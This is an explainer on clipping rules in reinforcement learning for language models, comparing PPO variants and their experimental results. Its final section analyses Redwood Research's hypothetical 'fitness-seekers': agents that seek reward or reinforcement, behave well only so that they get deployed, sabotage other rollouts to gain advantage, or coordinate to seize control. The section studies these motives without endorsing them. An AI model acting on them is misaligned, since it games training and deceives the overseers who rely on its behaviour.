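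Jin, Gao and colleagues trace most of the entropy collapse to rewarded tokens. A policy samples its likely tokens most often, so rewards mostly make those tokens even more likely. Entropy was 0.015 when the team trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or more, and 0.884 when they trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or less.

Removing the gradient from a small random subset of rewarded tokens raised entropy from 0.018 to 0.058. The upper bound also removes gradients from rewarded tokens, but it lowers entropy. The effects differ because a random subset consists mostly of likely tokens, while the upper bound selects unlikely ones whose probabilities have already risen.

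### Which models benefit, and at what bound

A higher upper bound doesn't help every model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested one on Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters. At each size they used a base model, trained only to predict text, and an "aligned" model with further training.

Raising the bound slowed the fall in entropy for the aligned models and improved their scores on maths benchmarks. For the base models, it hardly changed entropy and sometimes reduced accuracy. The paper attributes this to the base models' low clipping rate, about 0.003, and to their being too weak to find better solutions by exploring more.

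The low clip rate may not be the whole reason. In Chen and colleagues' random-reward runs, clipping changed whether entropy rose or fell even though the clip rate was only 0.001. The split between base and aligned models also doesn't hold in DAPO, where the entropy of a 32-billion-parameter base model rose with the higher bound. How strongly the rewards push entropy down could matter as much as the type of model, but none of these experiments varies the two separately.

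The best bound also differed by model size. The four-billion-parameter aligned model improved steadily as the bound went from 1.2 to 1.32, the highest value tested, so its best setting may be higher. The eight-billion-parameter aligned model did best at 1.28. *Tricks or Traps?* calls the smaller model's steady improvement a kind of "scaling law", which is a strong term for a trend in one model over a narrow range. The shaded bands around the paper's accuracy curves show fluctuations during training, so they can't be used to tell whether the best bound would be the same in another run.

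*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* also compared which tokens were clipped at different upper bounds. At 1.2, clipping mostly affected words that connect steps of an argument, such as "therefore", "if" and "but". At 1.28, it happened less often and mostly affected common words such as "is" and "the". This suggests that the higher bound lets the model change the direction of its reasoning more freely. The evidence is only partial, because "Wait", "Instead" and "Since" were still among the most clipped tokens at 1.28.

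In *Scaling Up RL*, Mingjie Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) found a higher upper bound useful in a much longer run. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. The model had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so it resembles the aligned models in *Tricks or Traps?* more than the base ones. An upper bound of 1.4 gave the best validation scores of the settings they compared and reduced entropy collapse. They combined it with a small KL penalty, which also kept entropy up.

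They also tested the lower bound. Tightening it from 0.8 to 0.9 raised entropy, as Park and colleagues would predict, but the model scored worse on AIME 2024. A tighter lower bound keeps entropy up by limiting how much training reduces the probability of penalised tokens, some of which belong to mistakes that training should remove. Raising the upper bound also increases entropy, but unlike tightening the lower bound, it lets a rewarded sample increase the probability of its unlikely tokens further.

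## Experiments that soften, move or remove the clip

A higher upper bound moves the point where a rewarded token loses its gradient, but the gradient still drops to zero there. Other methods change the gradient itself. In all of them, one sample contributes

$$\text{weight} \times \hat{A} \times \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

to the update. PPO's weight is r or zero, and each alternative replaces it with another function of the ratio and the advantage's sign.

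The alternatives differ most in how they treat a rewarded sample whose ratio is past the upper bound. Dual-clip PPO, Directional-Clamp PPO, ASPO and GSPO keep the zero gradient there and change other parts of the rule. CISPO caps the weight but keeps the gradient, so a larger advantage still gives a larger gradient. SAPO and DGPO are meant to reduce the gradient gradually. Clipping-free policy optimization (CFPO) adds a penalty that grows as the ratio moves away from 1 and pushes it back.

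The table gives the weights, with ε setting both bounds. A negative weight reverses the push.

| Method | Inside the range | Rewarded, ratio above 1+ε | Penalised, ratio below 1−ε | Rewarded, ratio below 1−ε | Penalised, ratio above 1+ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | r | 0 | 0 | r | r |
| Dual-clip PPO | r | 0 | 0 | r | r up to a constant c, then 0 |
| Directional-Clamp PPO | r | 0 | 0 | αr past a threshold, with α above 1 | αr past a threshold |
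| ASPO | 1/r if rewarded, r if penalised | 0 | 0 | 1/r, up to a cap | r, up to a cap |
| GSPO (s is the ratio of the whole response) | s | 0 | 0 | s | s |
| CISPO, without a lower bound | r | 1+ε | r | r | 1+ε |
| DGPO, recommended settings | r | √((1+ε)r) | r²/(1−ε) | r | r |
| SAPO | r × gate | r × gate | r × gate | r × gate | r × gate |
| CFPO | r(1−(r−1)/ε) if rewarded, r(1+(r−1)/ε) if penalised | Same formula, now negative | Same formula, now negative | Same formula, larger than r | Same formula, larger than r |

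SAPO's gate is sech²(τ(r−1)/2), which equals 1 when the ratio r is 1 and falls towards zero on both sides. The temperature τ sets how fast it falls.

The next table applies these weights to the earlier example, which has an action with probability 0.2, a learning rate of 0.1 and a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2. Training uses the same rewarded sample five times. Dual-clip PPO and Directional-Clamp PPO give the same results as PPO here, because they differ from it only when a ratio moves the wrong way.

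| Method | Weight at a ratio of 1.5 | Weight at a ratio of 4 | Final ratio, advantage 1 | Final ratio, advantage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| ASPO | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| CISPO | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.39 | 2.29 |
| DGPO | 1.34 | 2.19 | 1.39 | 2.46 |
| SAPO, τ = 1 | 1.41 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 2.48 |
| CFPO | −2.25 | −56 | 1.18 | 1.20 |

Tripling the advantage adds nothing under PPO or ASPO and almost nothing under CFPO. Under CISPO, DGPO and SAPO, it makes the action about twice as likely as before, instead of 1.4 times as likely.

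### Methods that keep the zero gradient

Dual-clip PPO limits the push on penalised actions that have become more likely, where PPO's weight has no limit. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From log π to π*, cite a 2020 paper on agents for multiplayer battle games as the source of dual-clip. For a negative advantage, it replaces the clipped objective with

$$L = \max\left( \min\left( r\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(r,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A} \right),\ c\hat{A} \right)$$

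With c = 3, the push grows until the ratio reaches 3 and then drops to zero. In the earlier case of an action that rose from a probability of 0.01 to 0.5, PPO's push was about 25 times its initial size, and dual-clip would remove it. This prevents the sample from causing a huge update, but it also means the sample no longer helps to correct the mistake, however large its penalty.

*Directional-Clamp PPO* (Karpel, Sabach and colleagues, 2025) strengthens the correction when an action's probability has moved in the wrong direction. In simulated robot tasks, about 40% of the ratios for rewarded actions were below 1 and about 35% of those for penalised actions were above 1, though most were only slightly off. The method multiplies a sample's weight by a constant α, greater than 1, once its ratio is further than a threshold β in the wrong direction. This cut the share of samples past that threshold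 from 6.9% to 4.3% for rewarded actions and from 6.2% to 4.1% for penalised ones.

With five runs per task, the average reward at the end of training rose by 38% on the hopper and by 26% on the swimmer and the humanoid, and changed by less than 3% on the other four tasks. The baselines on the hopper and humanoid were weak, with PPO scoring 938 and 901, against 2,849 and 6,621 in the Truly PPO experiments, although the simulator versions and training lengths may differ. A smaller β, which corrects more samples, made training worse. The team suspects that some movement in the wrong direction helps exploration.

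In the same paper, an outside team tests two opposite changes to the gradient past the clip. Leaky PPO keeps a reduced gradient there, with weight αr for an α below 1, so the size of the advantage still affects the update. The rollback method from the Truly PPO paper pushes the ratio back toward the clipping range. Each method beat plain PPO on five of the seven tasks. On the hopper, Leaky PPO scored 526 against PPO's 938, while rollback fell furthest behind PPO on the walker. These results don't settle whether a sample should have a gradient past the bound.

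ASPO changes the weight of rewarded tokens inside the clip range. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* that the ratio has a different role in GRPO than in PPO, because all tokens in a GRPO response share the same advantage and the ratio mainly determines how much of it each token gets. Among rewarded tokens, PPO's weight is then larger for those that have already become more likely. A rewarded token whose probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1 gets a weight of only 1/9.

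ASPO weights the gradient by 1/r instead of PPO's r, so a token with a ratio of 1/9 would get a weight of 9. It caps such extreme weights without removing the gradient. ASPO keeps the zero gradient past the upper bound, so a larger advantage still adds no reinforcement there. It also reinforces less than PPO just before the bound, with a weight of 0.83 instead of 1.2 at a ratio of 1.2.

To test the argument, the team trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO and fixed every ratio weight at 1. Final accuracy was about the same as with standard GRPO, and entropy fell more slowly. A version that weighted each rewarded token by its response's average ratio did better than the standard method. This supports their claim that differences between tokens' weights, rather than a missing correction for old data, cause the trouble.

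ASPO had higher average accuracy than GRPO over six maths benchmarks, with 59.3% against 53.5% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 65.0% against 61.6% for Qwen3-4B, 65.7% against 63.3% for Qwen3-8B and 71.8% against 68.8% for a 30-billion-parameter model. It also did better on coding benchmarks, by 4.2 and 2.9 points for the two smallest models. ASPO did better at every model size, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the comparison doesn't include the variation between training runs.

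### One ratio for a whole response

GSPO also has a zero gradient where the clip applies, but it clips whole responses, using the geometric mean s of each response's token ratios. Inside the clip range, s multiplies the average log-probability gradient of all the tokens in the response.

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* argues that token-level ratios can't correct for a change in policy as intended, because reweighting old samples works only on average over many samples and GRPO has a single sampled token at each position. The ratios instead add noise, which builds up over a long response. The paper proposes computing one ratio for the whole response, since the reward is also given for the whole response.

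In the paper's experiments, the clip range for s was 0.9997 to 1.0004. With this range, a rewarded response of 1,000 tokens can become about 1.5 times as likely before its gradient vanishes, and one of 10,000 tokens about 55 times as likely. The limit on reinforcement therefore depends heavily on the response's length, whereas a token-level bound of 1.2 is the same for every token.

The main comparison trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts, called experts, for each token. After one update, about 10% of the experts used for the same response changed, which made token ratios fluctuate. GRPO needed a workaround that replayed the old choice of experts, while GSPO trained stably without it. GSPO also scored higher on maths and coding than a GRPO baseline with a tuned clip range of 0.8 to 1.27, using the same amount of computation.

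GSPO probably works because of its clipping, not its ratio weight. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a model of the same type using GSPO's clipping, with and without the weight s, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. This isn't surprising, since s is almost always within a few ten-thousandths of 1 when clipping doesn't set the gradient to zero. *ARLArena* (2026), which sets out the clipping rules of GRPO, CISPO, SAPO and GSPO side by side, also describes clipping as central to keeping training on old samples stable.

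### A capped weight that keeps the gradient

MiniMax developed CISPO after a problem in training its reasoning model M1. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that GRPO failed to produce long reasoning. The team traced this to tokens such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha", which the base model gave low probabilities. After the first update on a batch, these tokens' ratios were often past the bound, so the tokens received no gradient from the remaining updates. DAPO's higher bound helped less than hoped with the 16 updates per batch used here.

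CISPO treats the ratio as a fixed number that multiplies the log-probability gradient, and clips that number instead of the objective:

$$\text{weight} = \text{clip}(r,\, 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})$$

The formula applies the same cap to positive and negative advantages, so it also limits the push on penalised tokens that have become more likely. If the upper bound is 1.2, a rewarded token at a ratio of 1.5 has a weight of 1.2, and its gradient is three times as large with an advantage of 3 as with an advantage of 1. The limit on one sample's reinforcement then comes from the learning rate, the number of updates and the size of the advantage. M1 uses GRPO's advantage, which is divided by the group's standard deviation, so its size is still capped.

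The formula allows a lower bound, but the MiniMax team set it too low to have any effect. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a later version with a lower bound of zero, which also has no effect. In both versions, a token that has become unlikely is weighted by its ratio.

Lambert describes CISPO as a trade-off between bias and variance, because capping the weight distorts the gradient a little but reduces its noise. He also describes a related method, TOPR, which uses one ratio per response. TOPR gives responses with a positive reward a weight of 1 whatever their ratio, so a larger reward always strengthens the update for them. For negative rewards, it limits the weight to between 0 and 1.

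In MiniMax's comparison on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, CISPO scored higher on AIME 2024 than GRPO and DAPO after the same number of training steps, and matched DAPO's score in half as many steps. The comparison covers only one model and one benchmark, and MiniMax invented CISPO. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that a 2025 study from outside MiniMax, by Khatri and colleagues, found CISPO to have the best long-run performance among recent algorithms for language models.

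Two 2025 papers report that CISPO can be unstable. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, which proposes a competing objective, finds that leaving some tokens' gradients unclipped can destabilise training. *Agentic Entropy-Balanced Policy Optimization* says that training with CISPO often oscillates when the policy explores a lot. Its method sets the gradient back to zero for penalised tokens whose ratio is below the lower bound, but not for rewarded tokens whose ratio is above the upper bound.

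That second criticism concerns a version of CISPO with an active lower bound. With a bound of 0.8, a penalised token that has fallen to a tenth of its old probability gets a weight of 0.8, eight times the 0.1 it would get under MiniMax's setting. The bound can therefore keep pushing down tokens that training has already suppressed.

### Weights that are meant to fade

A constant weight of 0.8 on the gradient of a log-probability equals a weight of 0.8/π on the gradient of the probability π, which grows without limit as π approaches zero. Fu and colleagues see this growth as the cause of training collapse in CISPO and similar methods. They designed DGPO to avoid it by measuring each weight against the gradient of the probability, whereas PPO uses the gradient of the log-probability.

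The argument is only partly convincing, because the probability gradient shrinks as fast as its weight grows, so their product doesn't explode. But a constant weight does keep lowering a suppressed token's score at almost full speed. DGPO slows this down by giving a penalised token at a ratio of 0.4 a weight of 0.2, compared with 0.8 under the floor.

Above the upper bound, DGPO's weight on the probability gradient falls as the token becomes more likely, but its weight on the log-probability gradient rises. With the recommended settings, the log-probability weight at ratio r is √(1.2r), which grows from 1.2 at the bound to 1.55 at a ratio of 2. A rewarded token past the bound therefore gets a stronger push than under CISPO, and extra advantage still counts in full.

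The team trained two reasoning models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, with 16 updates per batch and a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2. Their baselines include GPPO, the method of *Klear-Reasoner*, which holds the weight constant at 0.8 or 1.2 wherever PPO's is zero. CE-GPPO differs from GPPO only in its lower weight, which they set to 0.6. The table gives average accuracy over six maths benchmarks with 32 attempts per problem.

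| Method | 1.5 billion parameters (%) | 7 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.4 | 58.9 |
| CISPO | 47.8 | 59.3 |
| GPPO | 45.6 | 55.0 |
| CE-GPPO | 49.2 | 59.0 |
| ASPO | 48.9 | 59.0 |
| DGPO | 52.7 | 62.0 |

DGPO beat GRPO by 4.3 and 3.1 points on two models, and by 3.1 points on a third, 14-billion-parameter model. GPPO and CE-GPPO differ only in the weight they give penalised tokens whose ratio is below the clipping range, yet CE-GPPO scored about four points higher on both of the first two models. This suggests that penalising already suppressed tokens too strongly hurts performance, although GPPO, CE-GPPO and CISPO all collapsed late in training.

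The table is weaker evidence against CISPO and ASPO. Fu and colleagues' formula for CISPO includes a lower bound of 0.8, which MiniMax didn't use, and their formula for ASPO applies the 1/r weight to penalised tokens as well. If their code follows these formulas, they didn't test either method in its original form. They also found different best settings for DGPO on the two models by comparing scores on AIME 2025, one of the six benchmarks.

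The Qwen team at Alibaba developed both GSPO and SAPO. Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) object in *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* that GSPO discards a whole response when a few of its tokens have moved too far, so SAPO applies its gate to each token separately. If 20 of a response's 1,000 tokens have a ratio of 1.2, GSPO would drop all 1,000, while SAPO would keep them all and multiply the weight of those 20 by 0.99.

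*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives SAPO temperatures of 1.0 for positive advantages and 1.05 for negative ones, and at these settings the gate fades slowly. SAPO's full weight is the gate times the ratio r, so it first rises with r, peaks at about 1.57 when r is about 2, and drops below 1 only when r reaches about 3.5. For most rewarded tokens past PPO's bound, then, a larger advantage brings more reinforcement, as it does under CISPO. A larger advantage makes little difference only when r is 5 or more.

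The same fading also weakens penalties on tokens that have become more likely. If a penalised token has become ten times as likely, its weight is about 0.003, compared with 10 in PPO. Gao and colleagues want penalties to fade faster because penalising one token raises the scores of all the others, and most of the hundreds of thousands of tokens in a vocabulary are unsuitable.

"Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization" reports that SAPO trained stably for longer than GRPO and GSPO on maths and reached higher accuracy, though all three could eventually become unstable. A larger temperature for penalised tokens made early collapse much less likely. In over a billion tokens from later minibatches, most ratios were close to 1, where SAPO's gate does almost nothing. Its benefit must therefore come from a small share of tokens, or from the gradients it keeps that GRPO and GSPO would have removed.

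### A penalty that grows with distance

*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (CFPO; Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) replaces clipping with a quadratic penalty. The penalty comes from Simple Policy Optimization, which Xie and colleagues tested on simulated control tasks and Atari games. With ε = 0.2, a rewarded token's weight falls from 1 at a ratio of 1 to 0.55 at 1.1 and zero at 1.2, and is negative beyond that.

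The penalty scales with the size of the advantage, so a larger advantage moves the ratio faster toward the same best value. Çağatan and colleagues say that this scaling permits proportionally larger updates for larger advantages, but under their formula the best ratio is 1.2 for any positive advantage, as in Simple Policy Optimization. Past the bound, a larger advantage pulls the ratio back harder, so extra reward works against the action it came from.

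The team trained 80 models with up to 7 billion parameters on maths problems, varying the number of passes over each batch. With one pass and the whole batch in a single step, CFPO and GRPO are identical. With more passes, GRPO became unstable at around eight and collapsed by 16 in most configurations. CFPO stayed stable for longer and reached similar accuracy, but its reward rose more slowly early on. These runs reuse each sample many times, so a sample's own reward can move its probability ratio to the clipping bound, as in the worked example.

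The researchers also trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on human preferences, with two responses per prompt. The baseline was RLOO, a version of PPO without a value network. It computes a response's advantage as its reward minus the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a larger gap in reward gives a larger advantage.

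| Measure | Before training | RLOO | CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, win rate (%) | 3.5 | 18.2 | 17.1 |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length (%) | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 6.5 | 21.8 | 20.1 |
| IFEval, following precise instructions | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |

CFPO did slightly worse than RLOO on the uncorrected preference scores but better after adjustment for length, which suggests that RLOO's lead came partly from longer answers. CFPO's scores on standard tests of general ability also fell less, by 4–5% against 12–16% for RLOO. Without a KL penalty, CFPO led by 3.4 points on the length-corrected score. The paper reports no independent replication, and it doesn't separate the effect of CFPO's penalty from that of slower training. A smaller learning rate might also have kept RLOO's answers shorter.

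## Would an agent that seeks reinforcement stop valuing extra reward?

Clipping affects an agent's choices only if the agent cares about reinforcement, or if training has shaped it to act as though it does. *Fitness-Seekers*, a post about what AI systems might want after training, argues in a footnote that clipping might affect an agent's choices. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published the post on 29 January 2026.

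### Kinds of seeker

A fitness-seeker, in the post's terms, wants to do well in the process that selects its behaviour, or wants something that leads almost directly to doing well. Redwood Research considers such motives plausible because one simple goal covers every training task. An AI that plays along in training to serve a hidden long-term plan needs extra reasoning to link that plan to each task, and this reasoning may weaken because the tasks themselves don't require it.

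A reward-on-the-episode seeker chooses actions that bring high reward in the current episode. An episode here means all the actions that share a reward, which need not match a single transcript. If an AI writes a program and later earns a separate reward for reviewing it honestly, the review is a separate episode.

A return-on-the-action seeker cares only about the rewards that follow its current action. Their sum, with later rewards counting for less, is the action's return:

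$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \ldots$$

Basic policy-gradient training reinforces an action according to its return. When the only reward comes at the end, as is usual for language models, every action in an episode has the same return, so an agent that seeks reinforcement behaves the same as one that seeks reward. They can differ when rewards arrive along the way, because a reward at step 3 does not reinforce an action at step 5.

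A deployment influence seeker wants its current way of thinking to keep shaping the AI's behavior in deployment, and it would give up reward for that.

The reinforcement-seeker belongs between the return-on-the-action seeker and the influence seeker. It wants the next update to make its action, or the thinking behind the action, more likely. Redwood Research mentions high reinforcement on each action as a possible goal and uses return as a proxy for it. The proxy works as long as more return brings more reinforcement, but clipping can stop extra return from adding reinforcement.

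An "honest test" would separate the reinforcement-seeker from the influence-seeker. Developers offer an AI full control of its weights and training inside an isolated container, and tell it the truth about its situation. A reward-seeker that believed them would set its reward to the maximum. A reinforcement-seeker would presumably use that access to strengthen itself. An influence-seeker would behave well, because misbehaviour could stop developers from deploying it.

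### The argument from clipping

The footnote starts from the claim that clipping stops one round of training from changing an action's probability by more than about 20%. Past that point, an even higher or lower return would not change the probability further.

An agent that maximises expected return ignores the limit that clipping sets on reinforcement from one sample. It will give up a likely good result for a small chance of an enormous one if that raises its expected return, even though the enormous result would bring no more reinforcement than the good one. An agent that aimed to increase the future influence of its own way of thinking would refuse that trade, so training would favour it over the return-maximiser.

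Redwood Research suggests that training might produce an agent that seeks influence directly. In a footnote, it also calls it "quite plausible" that the agent keeps caring about return but on a bounded scale. Such an agent maximises the expected value of u(return), where u rises with return and levels off. For example, u could be a clamp, which leaves returns between −1 and +1 unchanged and replaces any other return with the nearer limit. Returns of 1, 10 and 1,000 would then all have a value of 1.

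The post puts little weight on clipping as a cause of influence-seeking, and more on the idea that being selected is a natural goal that many mechanisms could produce. For example, an AI might lose in training its original reason for wanting to be selected, but still want it. The clipping argument is based on reasoning about incentives, not on experiments.

### Rewards, advantages and ratios

The footnote calls the rule "advantage clipping", but a 20% limit on the change in an action's probability is PPO's ratio clipping. Schulman and colleagues do not clip the advantage.

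PPO can also clip advantages, separately from the ratio. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), a study of PPO for language models, describes normalising advantages within a minibatch and clipping the extremes. It finds that a severe limit on advantages has much the same effect as clipping the rewards. The token-level PPO code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* normalises the advantages without clipping them, then clips each token's ratio.

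Reward clipping comes closest to a bounded valuation. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) discusses DQN, an earlier Atari agent whose training clipped all rewards to between −1 and +1. Eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can bring 1,600 points, but in training it counted as +1, like any other event worth a point or more. Since most non-zero Atari rewards are larger than 1, the agent learned to collect rewards often, whatever their size, which sometimes led to qualitatively different behaviour. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls clipping a radical change of objective, though one that can work well when the frequency of rewards is a good proxy for their sum.

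| What the code clips | When a larger reward stops adding reinforcement | Limit on the change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | As soon as the reward passes the cap | None |
| Advantage | As soon as the advantage passes the cap | None |
| Ratio | On later steps, once the ratio has passed its bound | About 20% per iteration, apart from overshoot |

In the earlier example of an action with probability 0.2, an advantage of 10 took the ratio to 1.787 in one step, and ratio clipping then blocked further steps. With a cap of 3 on advantages and no ratio clipping, the first step would only take the ratio to 1.206. But a second step on the same sample would take it to 1.47, because advantage clipping limits the size of each step but not the number of steps.

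The footnote's conclusion follows directly from a cap on advantages, which makes extreme returns worthless from the first step. A cap on ratios makes them worthless only if training uses the sample more than once, and most of the published language-model runs described earlier use each sample once.

### A sure gain against a gamble

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions. The first always has an advantage of +1. The second has an advantage of +10 20% of the time and −1 the other 80%, which averages +1.2. An agent that maximises expected return chooses the second.

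An agent that maximises reinforcement has to know how training will treat the sample. The table gives the change in the ratio for the rare action from the section on theory, where each step adds 0.01 times the advantage to the log-probability until the ratio leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2.

| Steps on the sample | Sure option | Gamble, if won | Gamble, if lost | Gamble, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
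| 1 | +0.010 | +0.105 | −0.010 | +0.013 |
| 2 | +0.020 | +0.221 | −0.020 | +0.028 |
| 3 | +0.030 | +0.221 | −0.030 | +0.021 |
| 10 | +0.105 | +0.221 | −0.095 | −0.032 |
| 200 | +0.209 | +0.221 | −0.205 | −0.120 |

After one small step, the gamble gets more reinforcement than the sure option. The winning sample reaches its bound on the second step and gains nothing after that, while the losing sample keeps falling and the sure option keeps rising. From the third step on, the sure option is better.

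If the steps are small enough to stop exactly at the bounds, the sure option's probability ratio rises by 0.20. The gamble's ratio rises by 0.20 one time in five and falls by 0.20 otherwise, an average change of −0.12. Raising the prize from +10 to +1,000 would not change these results, because reinforcement here depends only on how often an action beats the baseline.

The same indifference applies to the size of losses. An action with an advantage of +0.1 in 60% of cases and −10 in the other 40% has an average advantage of −3.94, yet its ratio rises by an average of 0.04. An agent that sought reinforcement here would accept frequent large losses in exchange for frequent small gains. The footnote mentions lower returns only in a parenthesis, but this indifference to large losses is more worrying than the loss of interest in large rewards.

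The result changes again if the batch contains many samples of the same action. By Liu's rule, the best ratio then depends only on the sign of the mean advantage, which is positive for both options. The ratio ends at 1.2 for both, so an agent that sought reinforcement would be indifferent between them.

Language-model responses rarely share more than their opening words, so a gamble that is rewarded only at the end of a long answer usually gives one outcome per sample. Most of the runs described earlier also make a single pass, so the first row of the table describes them best. In that row, the gamble is the better choice for an agent that seeks reinforcement.

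### Where the example is too simple

Many training runs offer no unusually large rewards. *VinePPO* (2024), which studies how to credit individual steps in mathematical reasoning, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. It makes two passes over each batch with a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, so a sample's own reward could help to trigger its clipping, but no answer can earn more than 1. With only two possible rewards, every increasing function u ranks the options by their chance of success, so such training gives no advantage to an agent with a bounded interest in reward over one with an unbounded interest.

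The team also tried a reward of −1 for answers that hit the length limit, which did not improve performance. A third outcome is enough to distinguish the two kinds of agent. If the baseline is above 0, an agent that counts only how often it beats the baseline treats wrong and truncated answers as equally bad, while an agent that maximises expected reward prefers a wrong answer to a truncated one. The clipping argument therefore needs graded rewards, such as reward model scores or program speed.

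Another objection is that the cap resets each iteration. An action that beats the baseline every time can have its probability multiplied by 1.2 repeatedly, so reward keeps mattering over a whole run. Whether the size of the reward matters over a run depends on whether updates average over outcomes. When they do, clipped training can reach the same policy as unclipped training, as in the tournament study described earlier, and an agent that looked many iterations ahead would want the highest average reward. But if each iteration contains one sample of the gamble and trains it to its bound, repetition puts the gamble further behind the sure option. Over five iterations with one win and four losses, the gamble's probability falls to 1.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.49, of its starting value, while the sure option's probability, with five gains, rises to about 2.5 times its starting value.

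The sure option's lead also depends on the baseline, which a larger reward can raise. Suppose the sure option gives a reward of 1 and the gamble gives 10 or −1. With a baseline of 0, which would fit a policy that mostly does something worse than either, the advantages are those of the example. If the policy instead takes each option half the time and the value network predicts the average reward correctly, the baseline is 1.1. The sure option's advantage is then always −0.1, and training each sample to its bound lowers the sure option's ratio by 0.20. The gamble's ratio still falls by 0.12 on average, so the gamble now does better.

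A fully expected reward brings no reinforcement, with or without clipping. An agent that sought reinforcement would therefore want to beat expectations, which rise with its past results.

### Rewards that change other samples' reinforcement

In GRPO, the other responses to the same question set the baseline. Suppose three responses in a group of four take a sure reward of 1, and the fourth takes a gamble that pays 10 one time in five and −1 otherwise. The gamble's advantage is +1.73 if it wins and −1.73 if it loses, so it averages −1.04, against +0.35 for each sure response. On average, the update therefore favors the sure reward from the first step, before ratio clipping can act.

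This happens because dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the jackpot to the same size as the loss. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, the gamble's average advantage is +0.15 and the sure responses' is −0.05. For an agent in GRPO training, normalisation is therefore a better reason than clipping to stop valuing very large rewards, and it also applies in single-pass runs.

*REINFORCE++* (2025) normalises advantages over the whole batch instead of within a group. In a batch of 1,024 or more samples, the mean and standard deviation are nearly constant, so an ordinary sample hardly affects the others, but an extreme one can. If 512 responses earn 1, 511 earn 0 and one earns 100, the outlier's advantage is about 32. The correct answers lose most of their reinforcement, because their advantage falls from about +1 to +0.13.

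GRPO measures a response's advantage relative to the others in its group, so an agent could gain reinforcement by making the others do worse, even when its own reward cannot rise. Redwood Research lists "zero-sum" seekers, which want more reward than other attempts at the same input. In a GRPO group of four with two correct answers, each correct answer has an advantage of +1. If one could make the other fail, its own advantage would rise to +1.73 with no change in its reward. In most training setups a response cannot interfere with the others, but agents that share files or tools during training might be able to.

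### Different limits within one response

The tokens in a response share a reward but can have different limits on their reinforcement. A token that starts at a probability of 0.95 can reach a ratio of at most 1.053, while a penalty can still cut its ratio to 0.8. If training pushes the ratio to these limits, the token's probability rises on average only if the response beats the baseline at least 79% of the time. For a token that starts at 0.05, the break-even point is 50%. An agent that tried to maximise the reinforcement of a single token would therefore avoid risks for the likely token that it would take for the unlikely one.

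Redwood Research anticipates this, writing that clipping per action could leave the incentives of different actions "subtly misaligned with each other". That could be good for safety, because an agent that chooses each action only for that action's own return might find it harder to coordinate an attempt to seize control. Early actions in such an attempt would depend on later ones to share the gains, and each action would have an incentive to leave the risk to the others. Redwood doubts this would help much, because an agent that already controlled the rewards could repay its helpers while giving up almost nothing.

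The reinforcement of a whole response levels off gradually as the reward grows, because its tokens reach the clipping limit at different points. Rare tokens reach the upper bound after a smaller rise in score than common ones, so they stop gaining first while the more common ones continue. If training gave an agent a bounded valuation of return in this way, a sigmoid would describe it better than a clamp, because a sigmoid bends smoothly towards its limit.

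### From reinforcement to a goal

An agent could use its knowledge of the clipping rule to adapt its choices. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen's May 2026 follow-up for Redwood Research, predicts that fitness-seekers will learn new incentives from little data, because they mainly need to update their beliefs about what training rewards and can then work out which behaviour serves them best. A sentence in the prompt about the reward function might be enough.

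An agent would find it harder to act on the incentive created by clipping than on a description of the reward. It would need to know the clip range, the number of passes, how the code normalises advantages and roughly how likely its own action was. A language model may know common defaults from published papers, but it may not know the settings of its own run. In the table above, reducing the number of steps from three to two changes which option is better.

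Clipping could also give an agent a bounded interest in reward through training, even if the agent doesn't know about clipping. Redwood Research notes that a return-seeker doesn't have to calculate returns, only to generalise as if it wanted them. For this to happen, training tasks would have to offer frequent choices between a larger reward and a better chance of getting one. Redwood Research considers return-seeking somewhat less plausible when each action is a single token, because the model can do little computation per action.

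Some alignment researchers reject the premise that an agent would seek reinforcement, because reward may never become its goal. They argue that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. Rewarding a model for fixing software bugs strengthens its habits of reading error messages and checking edge cases. If thoughts about reward played no part in fixing the bugs, the reward does not create such thoughts. A process that selects for reward also need not produce an agent that wants reward, since it selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but most people want many other things more.

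If this is right, the question in the section's title has a false premise, but the arithmetic of the gamble still applies. Clipping changes which habits training strengthens, regardless of what the model thinks about. If training moved each sample's probability ratio to its clipping bound, a model whose risky fixes rarely work would lose the habit of trying them, even if an occasional success earned a huge reward. The model would appear to have stopped valuing large rewards, although it had never valued them.

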